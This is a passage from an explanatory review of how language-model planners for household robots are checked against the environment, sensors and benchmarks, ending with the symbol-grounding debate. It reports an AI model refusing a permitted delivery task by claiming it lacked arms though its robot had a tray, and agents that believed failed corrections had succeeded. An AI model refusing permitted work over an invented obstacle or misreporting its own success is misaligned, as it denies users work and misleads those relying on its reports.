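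Most of the remaining failures in Nam and colleagues' system were mismatches like these, in which it matched a phrase in the request to the wrong object or place. The system returned a plan for 149 of the 150 tasks, and all 149 plans ran to the end. A plan with this kind of mismatch satisfies every precondition, so the solver does not reject it.

Asking a person questions helps when a request doesn't make clear which object is meant, such as "the book I was reading yesterday". In ten such tasks, the system reached the goal eight times when a person answered its questions and once when it had to make its own assumptions.

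The description itself can also mislabel an object. In a demonstration by Ray and colleagues, the robot's graph listed a bag as a bicycle, so a search for bags would not have found it. The user noticed the mistake after asking the robot which objects were in its graph, and told it the correct label. The robot updated the graph and fetched the bag.

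## Checking actions against the environment

A written description may be out of date by the time the robot acts, so engineers also use the environment itself to correct the plan. Software can limit the agent to actions that the executor accepts, estimate whether an action would succeed before trying it, or try the action and report what went wrong.

### Limiting the agent to permitted actions

A model that writes freely produces steps that a person would understand but an executor would not. VirtualHome has no action called "microwave the chocolate milk", and a model may write "open TV" where the simulator expects "switch on TV". Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, replaced each step with the closest action that VirtualHome accepts:

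1. From 204 chores with known plans, the software picks the one whose name is most similar to the request and puts its plan in the prompt as an example.
2. The model writes several versions of the next step.
3. A second, smaller language model turns each version, and each of the 47,522 permitted actions, into an embedding. The software chooses the permitted action closest in meaning to one of the versions, with a bonus for versions that the planning model rated as likely.
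4. The software adds the permitted action to the plan in place of the original wording, and the model continues from there. If no permitted action is close enough, the plan ends.

The test covered 88 chores in seven simulated homes, and ten people judged whether each plan would accomplish its chore:

| Author of the plan | Plans that ran | Plans judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, writing freely | 18% | 65% |
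| Codex, permitted actions only | 79% | 55% |
| GPT-3, writing freely | 8% | 78% |
| GPT-3, permitted actions only | 73% | 66% |
| People, using VirtualHome's actions | 100% | 70% |

Many more plans ran, but fewer were correct. Some of the loss came from compound steps such as "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste", which no single action matches. Other plans ended early because VirtualHome lacks an action they needed. Plans that people wrote with the same actions scored only 70%, so the limited list probably lowers correctness for people and models alike. The size of the drop is uncertain because the scores had standard errors of five to eight points.

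A plan can run without being correct, so the share of plans that run means little on its own. The largest version of GPT-2, a much weaker model, produced plans that ran 39% of the time, mostly because it copied the example from the prompt. People judged only 29% of its plans correct.

The list of permitted actions also does not depend on the current state. "Put the groceries in the fridge" stays on the list even when the agent is holding nothing, so the agent can choose a permitted action and still fail.

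### Multiplying usefulness by the chance of success

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, added an estimate of whether an action would work in the current state. Their system, SayCan, controlled a one-armed robot in an office kitchen. For each skill on a fixed list, a language model gives the probability that the skill's description is the right next step for the instruction. A second program estimates the probability that the robot would complete the skill from where it is now. The robot then carries out the skill with the highest product:

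$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \; p(\ell_\pi \mid i) \; p(c_\pi \mid s, \ell_\pi)$

$\Pi$ is the list of skills, $\ell_\pi$ is the description of skill $\pi$, $i$ is the instruction, $s$ is the current state, and $c_\pi$ is the event that the robot completes the skill. The product is the chance that the skill moves the task forward, assuming a failed skill contributes nothing.

Suppose someone has spilled a drink, a sponge is on the counter and there is no mop in sight:

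| Skill | Language model's probability | Estimated chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the mop | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Pick up the sponge | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 |

The language model alone would choose the mop. SayCan multiplies the model's score for each skill by the estimated chance that the robot can carry it out, and it chooses the sponge, whose product is nearly ten times higher. SayCan then adds this step to the prompt and scores every skill again, repeating until "done" has the highest product.

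The estimate of success comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program practises a task and receives a reward for succeeding. Ahn and colleagues had a simulated robot practise picking up objects, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The program learned to predict the reward from the camera image. If 80 of 100 attempts from similar positions succeed, the average reward is 0.8, which is also the chance of success.

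In practice the predictions were about 0.2 when a pickup was impossible and 0.5 when it succeeded, so the researchers converted a prediction $v$ into a probability with $(v - 0.2)/0.3$, limited to the range from 0 to 1. A prediction of 0.44 for the sponge becomes 0.8, and 0.215 for the mop becomes 0.05.

The software used a learned estimate of whether an action was possible only for picking things up. For moving to a place, it used the distance, and it treated putting an object down as always possible. Even for pickups, the estimate came from a controller trained by reinforcement learning, while a different controller, trained on human demonstrations, moved the arm.

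The rule only ranks the options, so it can choose an action that is very likely to fail. If the sponge's chance of success also fell to 0.05, its product would be 0.015, and the robot would reach for the mop. Ahn and colleagues gave "done" a fixed chance of 0.1 so that the robot could stop when nothing was feasible. In this example, "done" would need a probability above 0.25 from the language model to be chosen, but the mop and the sponge take up 0.8 of the total, which leaves at most 0.2.

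The researchers gave the robot 101 instructions, with Google's PaLM as the language model. Three people judged each plan. The table compares SayCan with PaLM's most probable skill and with a method like Huang, Abbeel and colleagues', which maps freely written steps to the closest skill:

| Instructions | SayCan | Most probable skill | Free text mapped to skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 101 | 84% | 67% | 74% |
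| 11 that depend on the state of the robot and room | 64% | 18% | 36% |
| 15 that spell out what to do | 93% | 93% | 100% |

SayCan's estimates of whether an action would succeed made little difference when the instruction spelled out the task. They made a large difference when the right step depended on the situation, but that result comes from only 11 instructions, with seven successful plans (64%) using the estimates and two (18%) without them. Ahn and colleagues write that the estimates nearly double performance, which describes the fall in errors from 33% to 16% better than the change in success rate. About a third of SayCan's remaining errors came from wrong estimates of success.

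SayCan's robot completed 74% of the tasks in the practice kitchen and 60% in the real one. A correct plan can still fail when the arm moves, and SayCan had no good way to react when a skill failed despite a high estimated chance of success.

### Explaining why an action failed

An agent can recover from a failed action if the executor reports the failure, but the right response depends on the cause. If a gripper drops an object on 30% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, at least one of three attempts succeeds with probability $1 - 0.3^3$, or about 97%. If the gripper is already full, retrying will never work. The agent can't tell these two cases apart from the message "failed" alone.

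Raman, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Planning with Large Language Models via Corrective Re-prompting*, compared messages with different amounts of detail. When a step failed in VirtualHome, their software added a message to the plan, followed by "A correct step would be to", and the model filled in the rest. If the agent tries to put groceries in the fridge without holding them, the three messages are roughly:

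- *Bare refusal:* "Task failed."
- *Action named:* "I cannot put groceries in fridge."
- *Cause given:* "I cannot put groceries in fridge because I am not holding the groceries."

Raman, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *CAPE*, repeated the comparison with 100 chores in VirtualHome and with Spot, a four-legged robot that has one arm. They also tried adding three examples of errors with their corrections. The table gives the percentage of plans that people judged correct:

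| Message | VirtualHome, 2022 | VirtualHome, 2024 | Spot, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 30 | 41 | 18 |
| Action named | 30 | 42 | 20 |
| Cause given | 42 | 43 | 32 |
| Cause given, with examples | – | 47 | 45 |

Explaining why an action failed added about 12 points in the 2022 test and 13 on the robot, but less than two in the later VirtualHome test. The robot results come from only 12 trials. Four of the experimenters judged the 2022 plans, while paid outsiders judged the later ones. Explanations probably help, but how much is uncertain.

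In the 2022 test, 96% of plans ran when the model was told only that a step had failed, against 99% when it was also told why. A model that doesn't know why a step failed can replace it with anything the simulator allows, even if the replacement does nothing for the chore. When software tried the model's next-best candidates until one worked, 97% of plans ran, but people judged only 29% of them correct, compared with 36% when there was no correction at all. Refusing steps without explanation therefore produced plans that ran more often but did the chore less often.

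In one task, a Spot robot had to prepare for a run and tried to pick up an energy drink while holding a cap. After a message pointed out the cap, the model proposed putting it on the door. A second message reported that the robot was not near the door, so the model told it to walk there. The messages supplied the gripper's state and the robot's location, which the plan had not accounted for.

In the same study, Raman and colleagues built a version of SayCan whose estimates of success were always right because they came from the simulator's rules. All its plans ran in VirtualHome, but people judged only 29% of them correct. They explain that SayCan rules out an impossible step without indicating what would make it possible. An agent that needs to put down a cap before picking up a drink may never do so, because the language model gives "put down the cap" a low probability. The comparison is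 somewhat unfair to SayCan, as the researchers could score at most 1,500 of VirtualHome's roughly 50,000 possible actions at each step.

Error messages can give the cause of a failure only if someone has written down the preconditions of every skill and software can check them. Raman and colleagues also assumed that the robot carries out each skill perfectly once its preconditions hold, so their method doesn't cover failures such as a grip that slips.

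### Reporting the state of the task

An agent may also need to know what has changed elsewhere in the scene. In *Inner Monologue*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2022) gave a language model text feedback after each action: whether the action succeeded, which objects were present, which parts of the task were complete, and a person's answers to the model's questions. The model read this feedback and its earlier steps before choosing the next step.

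They tested some of this feedback in a simulated task where a robot arm moved blocks and bowls on a table, with random errors added to its camera image and movements. Averaged over eight tasks, the arm succeeded in 38% of attempts when the model received only the list of objects. Also telling the model whether the last action had succeeded raised this to 43%, and telling it which parts of the task were complete instead raised it to 51%. A report on the last action is not enough when the arm places a block correctly and then knocks over the tower. Part of the larger gain may have come from extra reasoning that the researchers added to the version that tracked the task.

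ReAct, another method from 2022, has the model write brief reasoning before each action and read the result afterward. A robot holding the salmon in front of a closed microwave might write that its gripper is full, put the salmon down and open the door. In SIMMER, ReAct nearly eliminated steps that could not run, but latent failures rose.

### Recovering in stages

More recent systems give the model a procedure for dealing with a failure. Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Multi-Stage Failure Recovery for Embodied Agents*, divided recovery into four stages:

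1. *Importance.* The model decides whether the failed step matters. If the agent could not clean a mug because the mug was already clean, it moves on.
2. *Preconditions.* The model looks for missing earlier steps, such as picking up a knife before slicing, and the agent carries them out and tries again.
3. *Workaround.* If nothing seems to be missing, the model proposes another way to achieve the same result, such as using a different knife.
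4. *Review.* If the task is still incomplete at the end of the plan, the model compares the scene with the task and adds whatever is missing.

They used this procedure on long household tasks in AI2-THOR, with GPT-4o as the model. The system completed 36% of one set of tasks and 31% of another, compared with 25% and 22% for the same starting plans without recovery. Given the same information in a single prompt, GPT-4o completed 31% of the first set, so dividing the work into stages probably helped. With either the precondition stage or the review removed, the system completed 32%, and with both removed it completed 26%.

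The causes of the failures limit what such a procedure can fix. The agent could not find the object in 41% of cases and stood in the wrong place to reach it in 32%. Picking something up with a full hand, putting something down with an empty one and slicing without a knife together accounted for only about 10%. The model proposed missing steps for 93% of the failures that reached the precondition stage, but only 14% of the failures at that stage then ended in success. Recovery was also easier than it would be in a home, because the simulator supplied exact information about the objects and could determine whether the task was complete.

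*SAGE* (2026) uses written rules to check each step before the agent acts, for example rejecting a plan that takes a potato from a closed fridge. The language model then rewrites only the remaining steps in that part of the task. When the researchers introduced failures during tasks, SAGE and the methods that rewrote the whole plan all recovered every time, but SAGE needed 2.4 to 3.3 times fewer calls to the model.

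Other systems store what they learn from a failure. When an agent in ALFWorld tried to take a potato from a countertop and received only "Nothing happens", the system in *RPMS* (2026) stored a rule that the agent must be at the location and any container must be open. A countertop has nothing to open, so this failure gave no evidence for the condition about containers. After a single success, the system also stored a rule about cooling objects and gave it a confidence of 1.0. Stored rules help an agent avoid repeating mistakes, but a wrong rule could also keep it from trying an action that would work.

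Researchers have also trained models directly on failures. *Recover, Don't Just Continue* (2026) describes introducing one error, such as a bad grip or an unmet prerequisite, into a successful robot run and replaying that part of the task. The training examples pair the outcome with its cause and a correction. Success rose by 6.1 points on one set of tasks, where an unchanged model controlled the robot's movements, and by 13.9 points on others, where GPT-5.5 carried out the plans.

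### Failures that feedback misses

The training examples in *Recover, Don't Just Continue* include only failures that the robot could observe and recover from. Feedback on other failures can arrive too late or not at all.

Feedback from the environment comes too late to prevent the damage from an *irreversible action*. RPMS describes an agent in ScienceWorld, a text game about science experiments, that had to melt water and wrote "focus on stove". The game ended at once with a score of −100. RPMS recorded this failure three times and stored a rule to check the object first, which can help only in a later game. A robot that has microwaved a fork cannot undo the damage after reading the error message. A check before the action, like the one in SAGE, could prevent the damage if its rules covered metal.

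*Silent harm*, such as lettuce sliced on a contaminated board, produces no error message. Some silent mistakes are discovered too late. *When Robots Do the Chores* (2026) describes an agent that put a book in the wrong place without noticing. The mistake caused trouble only when the agent tried to pick up a second book, and the component that corrects errors could not recover, so the task ended. The same component could fix a failed attempt to slice bread, because it could detect that the bread was not on a surface.

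A model can also misread the feedback it gets. *From Language to Action* (2026) describes agents that hallucinated during recovery and then failed again while believing they had succeeded, so asking the same model whether its correction worked may not be enough.

Missing skills are a problem for every method that chooses from a list of skills. If a robot running SayCan has no skill for wiping, the most it can do about a spill is bring a sponge. Ahn and colleagues name the range and reliability of the robot's skills as the main limit on their system. They left drawers out of their main tests because the robot could not open them reliably. When they added drawer skills, SayCan planned all 21 drawer requests correctly, but the robot completed only 33% of them.

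A person can sometimes supply the missing skill. *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (2026) describes earlier work in which a person takes remote control of the robot after an action fails. The software records the movement so that the robot can reproduce it.

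## Cameras and other sensors

Software can stop a robot from reaching into a closed fridge only if it knows that the fridge is closed. A simulator can look this up in its own records, but in a real kitchen a sensor has to detect it. Different facts need different sensors:

- *Visible facts.* A camera can show that an object is absent, that something is already in the microwave or that a plate is dirty.
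- *Measurements.* Whether a mug fits the gripper and whether a shelf is within reach depend on lengths, which an ordinary photograph does not give. A depth camera or a lidar, which measures distance with laser light, can supply them.
- *Facts that need contact.* A robot usually has to pull a drawer to find out that it is stuck, or lift a kettle to find out how full it is. Heat also needs a sensor of its own, because a hot pan can look the same as a cold one.

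Software can turn any of these readings into text, so even a text-only agent can benefit from a sensor. But no sensor detects a hidden constraint. A camera could show that the car is in the driveway, but not that it has to be at the car wash.

### Planning with and without images

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *EmbodiedBench*, tested 19 vision-language models on 1,128 tasks in four simulated environments. In two of the environments, the model chose complete skills, such as "pick up the apple". In the other two it chose individual movements, either steps and turns towards an object or seven numbers that set a robot arm's position, angle and grip. The researchers also ran GPT-4o without the camera images. The table gives the percentage of tasks it completed:

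| Task | The model chooses | With images | Without images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chores in AI2-THOR | Skills | 56.3 | 58.0 |
| Moving objects around a home in Habitat, another simulator | Skills | 59.0 | 56.0 |
| Travelling to an object | Movements | 57.7 | 17.4 |
| Handling objects with a robot arm | Movements | 28.9 | 16.2 |

GPT-4o planned chores about as well without images as with them, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini did slightly better without them. The text already contained most of what a planner needed. It listed the permitted skills, which named the objects, and the simulator reported whether each action had worked and sometimes why it had failed. The skill "find an apple" also carried out the search. When the researchers removed the simulator's reports, GPT-4o's success on basic chores fell by ten points, even though it still had the images.

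Images helped GPT-4o with long tasks in Habitat, where it completed 64% with them and 36% without. The robot there can travel only to pieces of furniture, so it has to visit several to find an object, and an image shows what is on each one. But each percentage comes from only 50 tasks, and images made no difference to long chores in AI2-THOR.

Movements depend much more on vision. Without a camera, an agent looking for a laptop learns little beyond whether it has bumped into something, and GPT-4o's success rate on the longest of these tasks fell from 55% to zero. The robot arm's success rate fell less, probably because its prompt also gave estimated positions for the objects.

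Giving an agent a camera does not correct its planning errors. Yang and colleagues examined 110 of GPT-4o's failures on tasks where it was given images. In the AI2-THOR chores, only 4% were perception errors, while 23% were missing steps and 22% were invalid actions. In the robot-arm tasks, 33% were perception errors. Newer models probably make fewer perception and planning errors.

### Occupied, used and dirty objects

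A camera should matter more when something is wrong with an object and no text mentions it. *ADAPT* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) created such situations in DynAfford, a benchmark of household tasks in AI2-THOR where some objects are unusable at the start. A microwave might be occupied, a pan already used or a cloth dirty. The instruction stayed the same, so an agent told to "put cloth into the drawer" succeeded only if it noticed the dirt and washed the cloth first.

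The table gives the percentage of tasks that three agents completed in rooms they had not met in training. LLM-Planner uses a language model, while FILM and CAPEAM learned household tasks from demonstrations:

| Agent | All objects usable | Some objects unusable | Some unusable, with ADAPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Planner | 4.8 | 0.0 | – |
| FILM | 16.7 | 1.8 | 10.8 |
| CAPEAM | 37.1 | 1.4 | 3.7 |

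The researchers gave CAPEAM correct subgoals, so its plan was sound apart from the unusable object, but it still failed nearly every time. The language-model agents were too weak for their results to show much about this problem. SayCan, for example, completed none of these tasks even when every object was usable.

ADAPT is a check that Chen and colleagues added to the two stronger agents. It works in three steps:

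1. Before an action on a type of object that can become unusable, a vision-language model checks whether the object is in view.
2. Another copy of the model, which the researchers trained further for this purpose, compares the current view with two reference images, one of a usable object and one of an unusable one.
3. If the object is unusable, a language model chooses an action that would solve the problem, such as waiting or cleaning. The agent then returns to its original plan.

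In one task, CAPEAM had to heat an egg, but the microwave was occupied. It tried to open the microwave, failed, and turned right and left until the attempt ended after 797 steps, even though the microwave had since become free. With ADAPT, CAPEAM waited and finished in 206 steps.

Chen and colleagues report that ADAPT raised FILM's success rate in unfamiliar rooms by 73%, from 9.3% to 16.2% across all tasks. On the tasks with unusable objects, FILM's success rose about sixfold, but CAPEAM's rose only from 7 to 18 of 493 tasks. The researchers also added a "wait" action to support ADAPT, and that action may account for some of the gain.

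Results depend heavily on which model judges the images. The researchers trained LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model, on images from the benchmark's own demonstrations. It judged usability correctly in 75% of cases, beating larger commercial models by more than ten points on average. When GPT-4o did the judging, CAPEAM met 10.9% of its goal conditions on the tasks with unusable objects, compared with 18.3% with no check. An unreliable check can therefore do harm, because the agent waits for things that are already free or cleans things that are already clean.

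The small model's advantage may not extend beyond the simulator. Unlike GPT-4o, it had been trained to recognise how AI2-THOR draws a dirty cloth, and real cloths get dirty in many more ways.

In a further comparison, apparently on a smaller set of tasks, CAPEAM completed 6% of tasks on its own, 28% with ADAPT and 46% with a simple rule that used the objects' true states from the simulator. Better recognition of those states could therefore have raised ADAPT's result by up to 18 points, but more than half the tasks failed even with the true states available.

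### Sizes and reach

Dirt shows up in an image, but lengths are harder to judge. Gundawar, Sagar and Senanayake (2025), in *PAC Bench*, tested whether vision-language models can tell from images what makes an action possible. They asked about three things:

- *Properties*, such as whether a container is sealed. Llama 4 Maverick had the best average, 49%.
- *Affordances*, meaning the typical uses of an object. Llama 4 Scout named at least one correct use 41% of the time, the best average. Hardly any model named all of an object's uses.
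- *Constraints*, such as whether the robot can stack one object on another and, if not, why.

The constraint questions separate visible facts from measurements. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models, averaged over three camera arrangements. The first four columns come from simulated scenes and the last from photographs of a real humanoid robot at a table:

| Model | Another object in the way | Unstable stack | Sizes do not match | Out of reach | Real robot |
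|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60 | 13 | 13 | 17 | 13 |
| Qwen 3 | 50 | 63 | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 57 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 22 |

Three of these models could often detect that a block had another on top of it. None of the 17 models tested did well on sizes or reach, which is consistent with the idea that ordinary images are a poor source of measurements.

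The scores are too odd to support a stronger conclusion. Random answers to a yes-or-no question would be right about half the time, so the zeros mean either that the models almost always judged the action possible or that the grading required a particular reason. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0% on object colours in one set of photographs and 50% in another, which suggests that some answers failed because of their format. Gundawar and colleagues also give Qwen 3's average on constraints as 3.3%, but its individual scores average about 25%. That is slightly higher than the average for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they call the strongest model.

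The tests did not specify a particular robot, so some of the models' wrong answers about reach may reflect missing information, such as arm length, rather than poor vision.

Software can often measure a position better than a model can estimate it from an image. In EmbodiedBench's arm tasks, software drew numbered boxes around the objects in the image to match them with their measured positions. Without the boxes, GPT-4o's success rate on basic tasks fell from 39.6% to 27.1%.

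A robot with a distance sensor can still hit a table if its instructions ignore the sensor. In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), two teams of employees with little robotics experience programmed robot dogs to fetch a beach ball, and only one team could use Claude. That team told its robot to move at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away. The command did not use readings from the robot's lidar. The event's organiser grabbed the robot and switched it off before it did any damage.

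The same team had a different problem with colour. Because its ball was green, the team trained the robot's software to detect green balls, and at first the robot could not find the ball on green artificial grass. The camera worked, but the people had chosen a feature that did not distinguish the ball from its surroundings.

### Stairs and wheels

In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) had language models control a small wheeled robot with a camera, a lidar and a map of the building. They set six tasks based on delivering butter, such as finding the packages by the entrance and picking out the one most likely to contain butter. Each model tried each task five times. Three people also controlled the robot remotely with the same tools, without knowing the tasks or the layout in advance.

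People succeeded in 95% of the tasks on average, compared with 40% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the models, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 with 37% and GPT-5 with 30%. In one task, the person waiting for the robot had moved away from the place marked on the map, and the robot had to notice this with its camera and ask where they were. Every person noticed, but every model failed on all five attempts. A better sensor would not have helped much, because the camera could already have shown the models what they needed.

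Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which had received extra training in reasoning about physical surroundings, succeeded in 8 of 30 attempts (27%), compared with 12 of 30 for the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sharrock and colleagues conclude that this kind of training does not improve performance on their tasks. The comparison is weak evidence for that, because the gap is only four successes and the robot model's speed suggests that Google built it on the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers did not test.

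The robot also had several problems with stairs, which need different remedies. At first the model tried to drive down them because it did not know it had wheels. It began to avoid stairs after the researchers told it, but it often failed to tell them from ramps or other surfaces, which information about its wheels could not fix. When it did recognise stairs and moved closer to photograph them as a warning, it drove over the edge because it controlled small movements poorly.

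Sharrock and colleagues point out that nobody could list every physical limit of a more complex robot in a prompt. Even stating the limits does not always work. Llama 4 Maverick declined to deliver butter because it had no arms, although its prompt described the robot's body and the robot had a tray for carrying things.

### Weight and touch

Cameras cannot show some facts about a scene. A robot that pours coffee blocks its own view with its arm, and a closed kettle looks the same whether it is full or empty.

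In *Embodied large language models enable robots to complete complex tasks*, Mon-Williams, Li and colleagues (2025) gave a robot arm a depth camera and a force sensor, and had GPT-4 write the code that controlled the arm. Someone told the robot that they were tired and asked for a hot drink. GPT-4 chose coffee, and the robot found a mug, scooped the coffee and poured the water.

The camera found an unobstructed white cup every time. When something hid 20% to 30% of the cup, it succeeded about 90% of the time, and when something hid 80% to 90%, only about 20%. The force sensor does not need to see the cup. As water leaves the kettle, the force needed to hold it up falls, and the robot can calculate how much it has poured:

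$m \approx \frac{\Delta F}{g}$

Here $m$ is the mass of the water poured, $\Delta F$ is the fall in the upward force and $g$ is the strength of gravity, about 9.8 newtons per kilogram. If the force falls by 1.5 newtons, the robot has poured about 0.15 kg, or 150 g. The error was about 5 g for every 100 g when the robot tilted the kettle slowly, and larger when it tilted faster, because the formula leaves out the forces from acceleration.

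The robot also uses force to tell when a movement is complete. When it puts a mug down, the table pushes back, and the robot treats the peak in this upward force as a sign that the mug is in place. *Touch* can do something similar inside a container that a camera can't see into. In *Human-taught sensory-control synergy for universal robotic grasping*, another coffee-making robot uses pressure sensors on its hand to tell whether its spoon has reached the powder.

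Mon-Williams and colleagues also limited the arm's speed and capped its force at 20 newtons, roughly the weight of a two-kilogram object. These limits are part of the basic movement code, so GPT-4 cannot override them. They protect against violent movements but not wrong plans, such as pouring hot water into the sugar bowl.

The experiment shows that the robot could make coffee with a force sensor, but not how often it would have failed without one. A comparison with another system on 80 written requests tested only the plans. Some affordances, including those of the kettle, spoon and door handle, were supplied in advance, so the robot did not have to work out how to hold them.

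Recent robots have done surprisingly well without force sensors. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the roboticist Benjie Holson describes 15 chores he designed to be hard, such as using a key and spreading peanut butter. He expected some to require a sense of force. Within months, the company Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 using only cameras. A camera close to the robot's fingers shows how far the rubber fingertips, the knife and the bread bend, and the software learns to infer the force from the bending.

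A wrist camera can replace the force sensor, but the knife must still touch the bread, because the bread bends only when the knife presses on it. A text-only agent could use this method only if another component described the bending to it.

### Where robots stood in 2026

A model with sensors still has to turn their readings into movements. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026) tested this with a simulated robot arm and kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. After each movement, the model received images and readings from force sensors in the gripper, and it had to work out the objects' positions itself. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed 5.5% of the tasks, and many others completed none. Newer models rarely finished a task, but they were better than older ones at reaching and grasping the right object.

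The models did much better when they supervised a vision-language-action model, a program that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. The best supervisors nearly matched the program's results when it ran alone, and they improved on it in tasks it could not do by itself. Older models interfered with the program and made its results much worse. The review *Large Language Models in Sensor-Driven Control Systems* similarly finds language models most credible as interpreters and supervisors, rather than as replacements for the software that controls movement.

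Speed is another obstacle. Berman and colleagues paused the simulator while the models they tested decided what to do. Balancing a legged robot in real time would take about 83 commands per second, and those models issue less than one.

Some tests covered facts that a camera cannot show. In one, a robot dog had to reach a visible goal while invisible walls blocked the direct path, so it could find an obstacle only by failing to get past it. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 15% and the newer Opus 4.7 scored 3%. In another, the robot turned less far than the model had instructed, and the model had to notice this from the next image. Opus 4.7 scored 24 points higher than Opus 4.6 on this test, so progress on one kind of feedback apparently does not guarantee progress on another.

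Anthropic's researchers also repeated the robot-dog experiment with no people on the team. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) report in *Project Fetch* that Opus 4.7 took under ten minutes for four tasks, such as connecting to the robot's camera and lidar, that had taken the faster human team about three hours. But Opus 4.7 could not fetch the ball. Its program moved the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the starting point, with too little control to bring it back. People steering by hand succeeded because they saw the ball drift and adjusted the next nudge. One researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that succeeded, and Ilie and colleagues expect that current models could do the same with more time and support.

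Companies also train models to reason about physical scenes, but answering questions well does not show how well these models would act. According to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), Cosmos-Reason2-32B led 25 models in June 2026, scoring 70.8 on the understanding part of Physical AI Bench. Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, the successor to the model in Butter-Bench, objected to few of Yeke and colleagues' unworkable instructions until the prompt allowed it to refuse.

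A robot's success in homes depends heavily on how much it has practiced the particular task. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports Stanford's estimate that robots fail at about 88% of household tasks. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reports that Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded in about 52% of attempts at Holson's chores, after up to nine hours of training data for most of them. In the demonstrations, the robot turned its key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests it had learned those particular locks.

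Rivière and Denain found that robots can now fold laundry and tidy up in unfamiliar homes. Rivière and Denain still list unexpected object states, such as a nearly full dishwasher or food dried onto a plate, as an open problem. A camera can capture both, but the robot also has to recognise that they require a different action.

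## What the errors show about language without bodily experience

A robot whose camera shows food dried onto a plate still has to work out that the plate needs soaking. People learn this by washing dishes. Some linguists, philosophers and psychologists doubt that a system could learn it from text, because they doubt that text alone can give words any meaning. Others think text supplies much of what words mean.

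The errors of text-only agents look like good evidence for the doubters, but a wrong action can come from at least three different gaps. Suppose a robot switches on a microwave with a fork inside:

- *No meaning.* Nothing connects the word "fork" in the robot's text with actual forks.
- *Missing knowledge.* The model never learned that metal can spark in a microwave.
- *Missing information about the scene.* The model knows about metal, but the description doesn't mention the fork.

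An experienced cook who didn't look inside the microwave could also heat a fork left there. Errors that come from missing information about the scene are therefore poor evidence about the value of bodily experience.

### The dictionary and the octopus

*Grounding* is the connection between words or symbols and the things they are about. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asks how anyone could learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese, where each entry leads to more entries. Someone who already speaks another language might manage it by drawing on that language and their experience of the world, as people who decipher ancient scripts do. Harnad thinks nobody could learn a first language this way. A program that handles symbols only by their shape is in the same position, and its output has meaning only because human readers supply it.

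In Harnad's solution, a system first learns through its senses to tell things apart, then to recognise categories such as horses. The names of those categories become its first words, and it can then learn other words from descriptions. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from the phrase "a horse with stripes". So Harnad thinks only some words must be learned from experience.

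Harnad was writing about programs that follow explicit rules, and he thought neural networks might learn the sensory categories. Language models are neural networks, but a model trained only on text has no senses to learn them with. Harnad later argued in *Language writ large* that ChatGPT completely lacks this connection to the world, and that constraints in human language itself may explain some of ChatGPT's coherence.

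Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn meaning even in principle. They define meaning as a relation:

$M \subseteq E \times I$

$E$ is the set of expressions in a language, and $I$ is the set of things speakers intend to communicate. $M$ pairs expressions with intentions, such as "Open the window!" with a speaker's wish to have a particular window open. Understanding an expression means recovering the intention behind it. A system trained only on text receives expressions without the intentions they are paired with.

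Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and chat by telegraph through an underwater cable. An octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns which replies tend to follow which messages. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for comments, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B often wrote that after similar messages. Then a bear attacks A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what sticks or bears are. When Bender and Koller typed a similar plea into GPT-2, the output was "You're not going to get away with this!"

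Bender and Koller's argument combines a claim about meaning with a prediction about behaviour. The claim follows almost directly from their definition of meaning as a relation, since a learner that sees only one side of a relation cannot learn what is on the other. The prediction is that the octopus will eventually fail at a practical problem it has not met before. To the objection that more text would help, Bender and Koller reply that people keep having new things to communicate, so the octopus would have to memorise endless pairs of messages and replies. Their reply assumes that the octopus can only memorise. A system that had learned from text that sticks are rigid, that people can sharpen them and that bears avoid pain could combine these facts into advice that nobody had written down. The octopus also overheard only two people, whereas a language model has trained on a large share of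 what people have written about bears.

Bender and Koller also limit their argument to systems trained only to predict text. They accept that training data can carry some meaning if it links text to something else, as computer code does when it includes tests of what each program should output. Most current chat assistants also train on people's judgments of their answers, and many train on images, so the strict argument probably does not apply to them.

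### Experience, simulation and goals

Other researchers ask which kinds of experience a learner needs. Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020), in *Experience Grounds Language*, describe five levels, starting with small collections of text. The table shows the other four, with a question or fact for each:

| What the learner has | What it should be able to work out |
|---|---|
| Text from the internet | Oranges and baseballs both roll |
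| Sight and sound | Will this car fit through that tunnel? |
| Action in the world | Would a ceramic or a paper plate make a better frisbee? |
| Dealings with other people | "BULL" painted on a fence warns of an animal on the other side |

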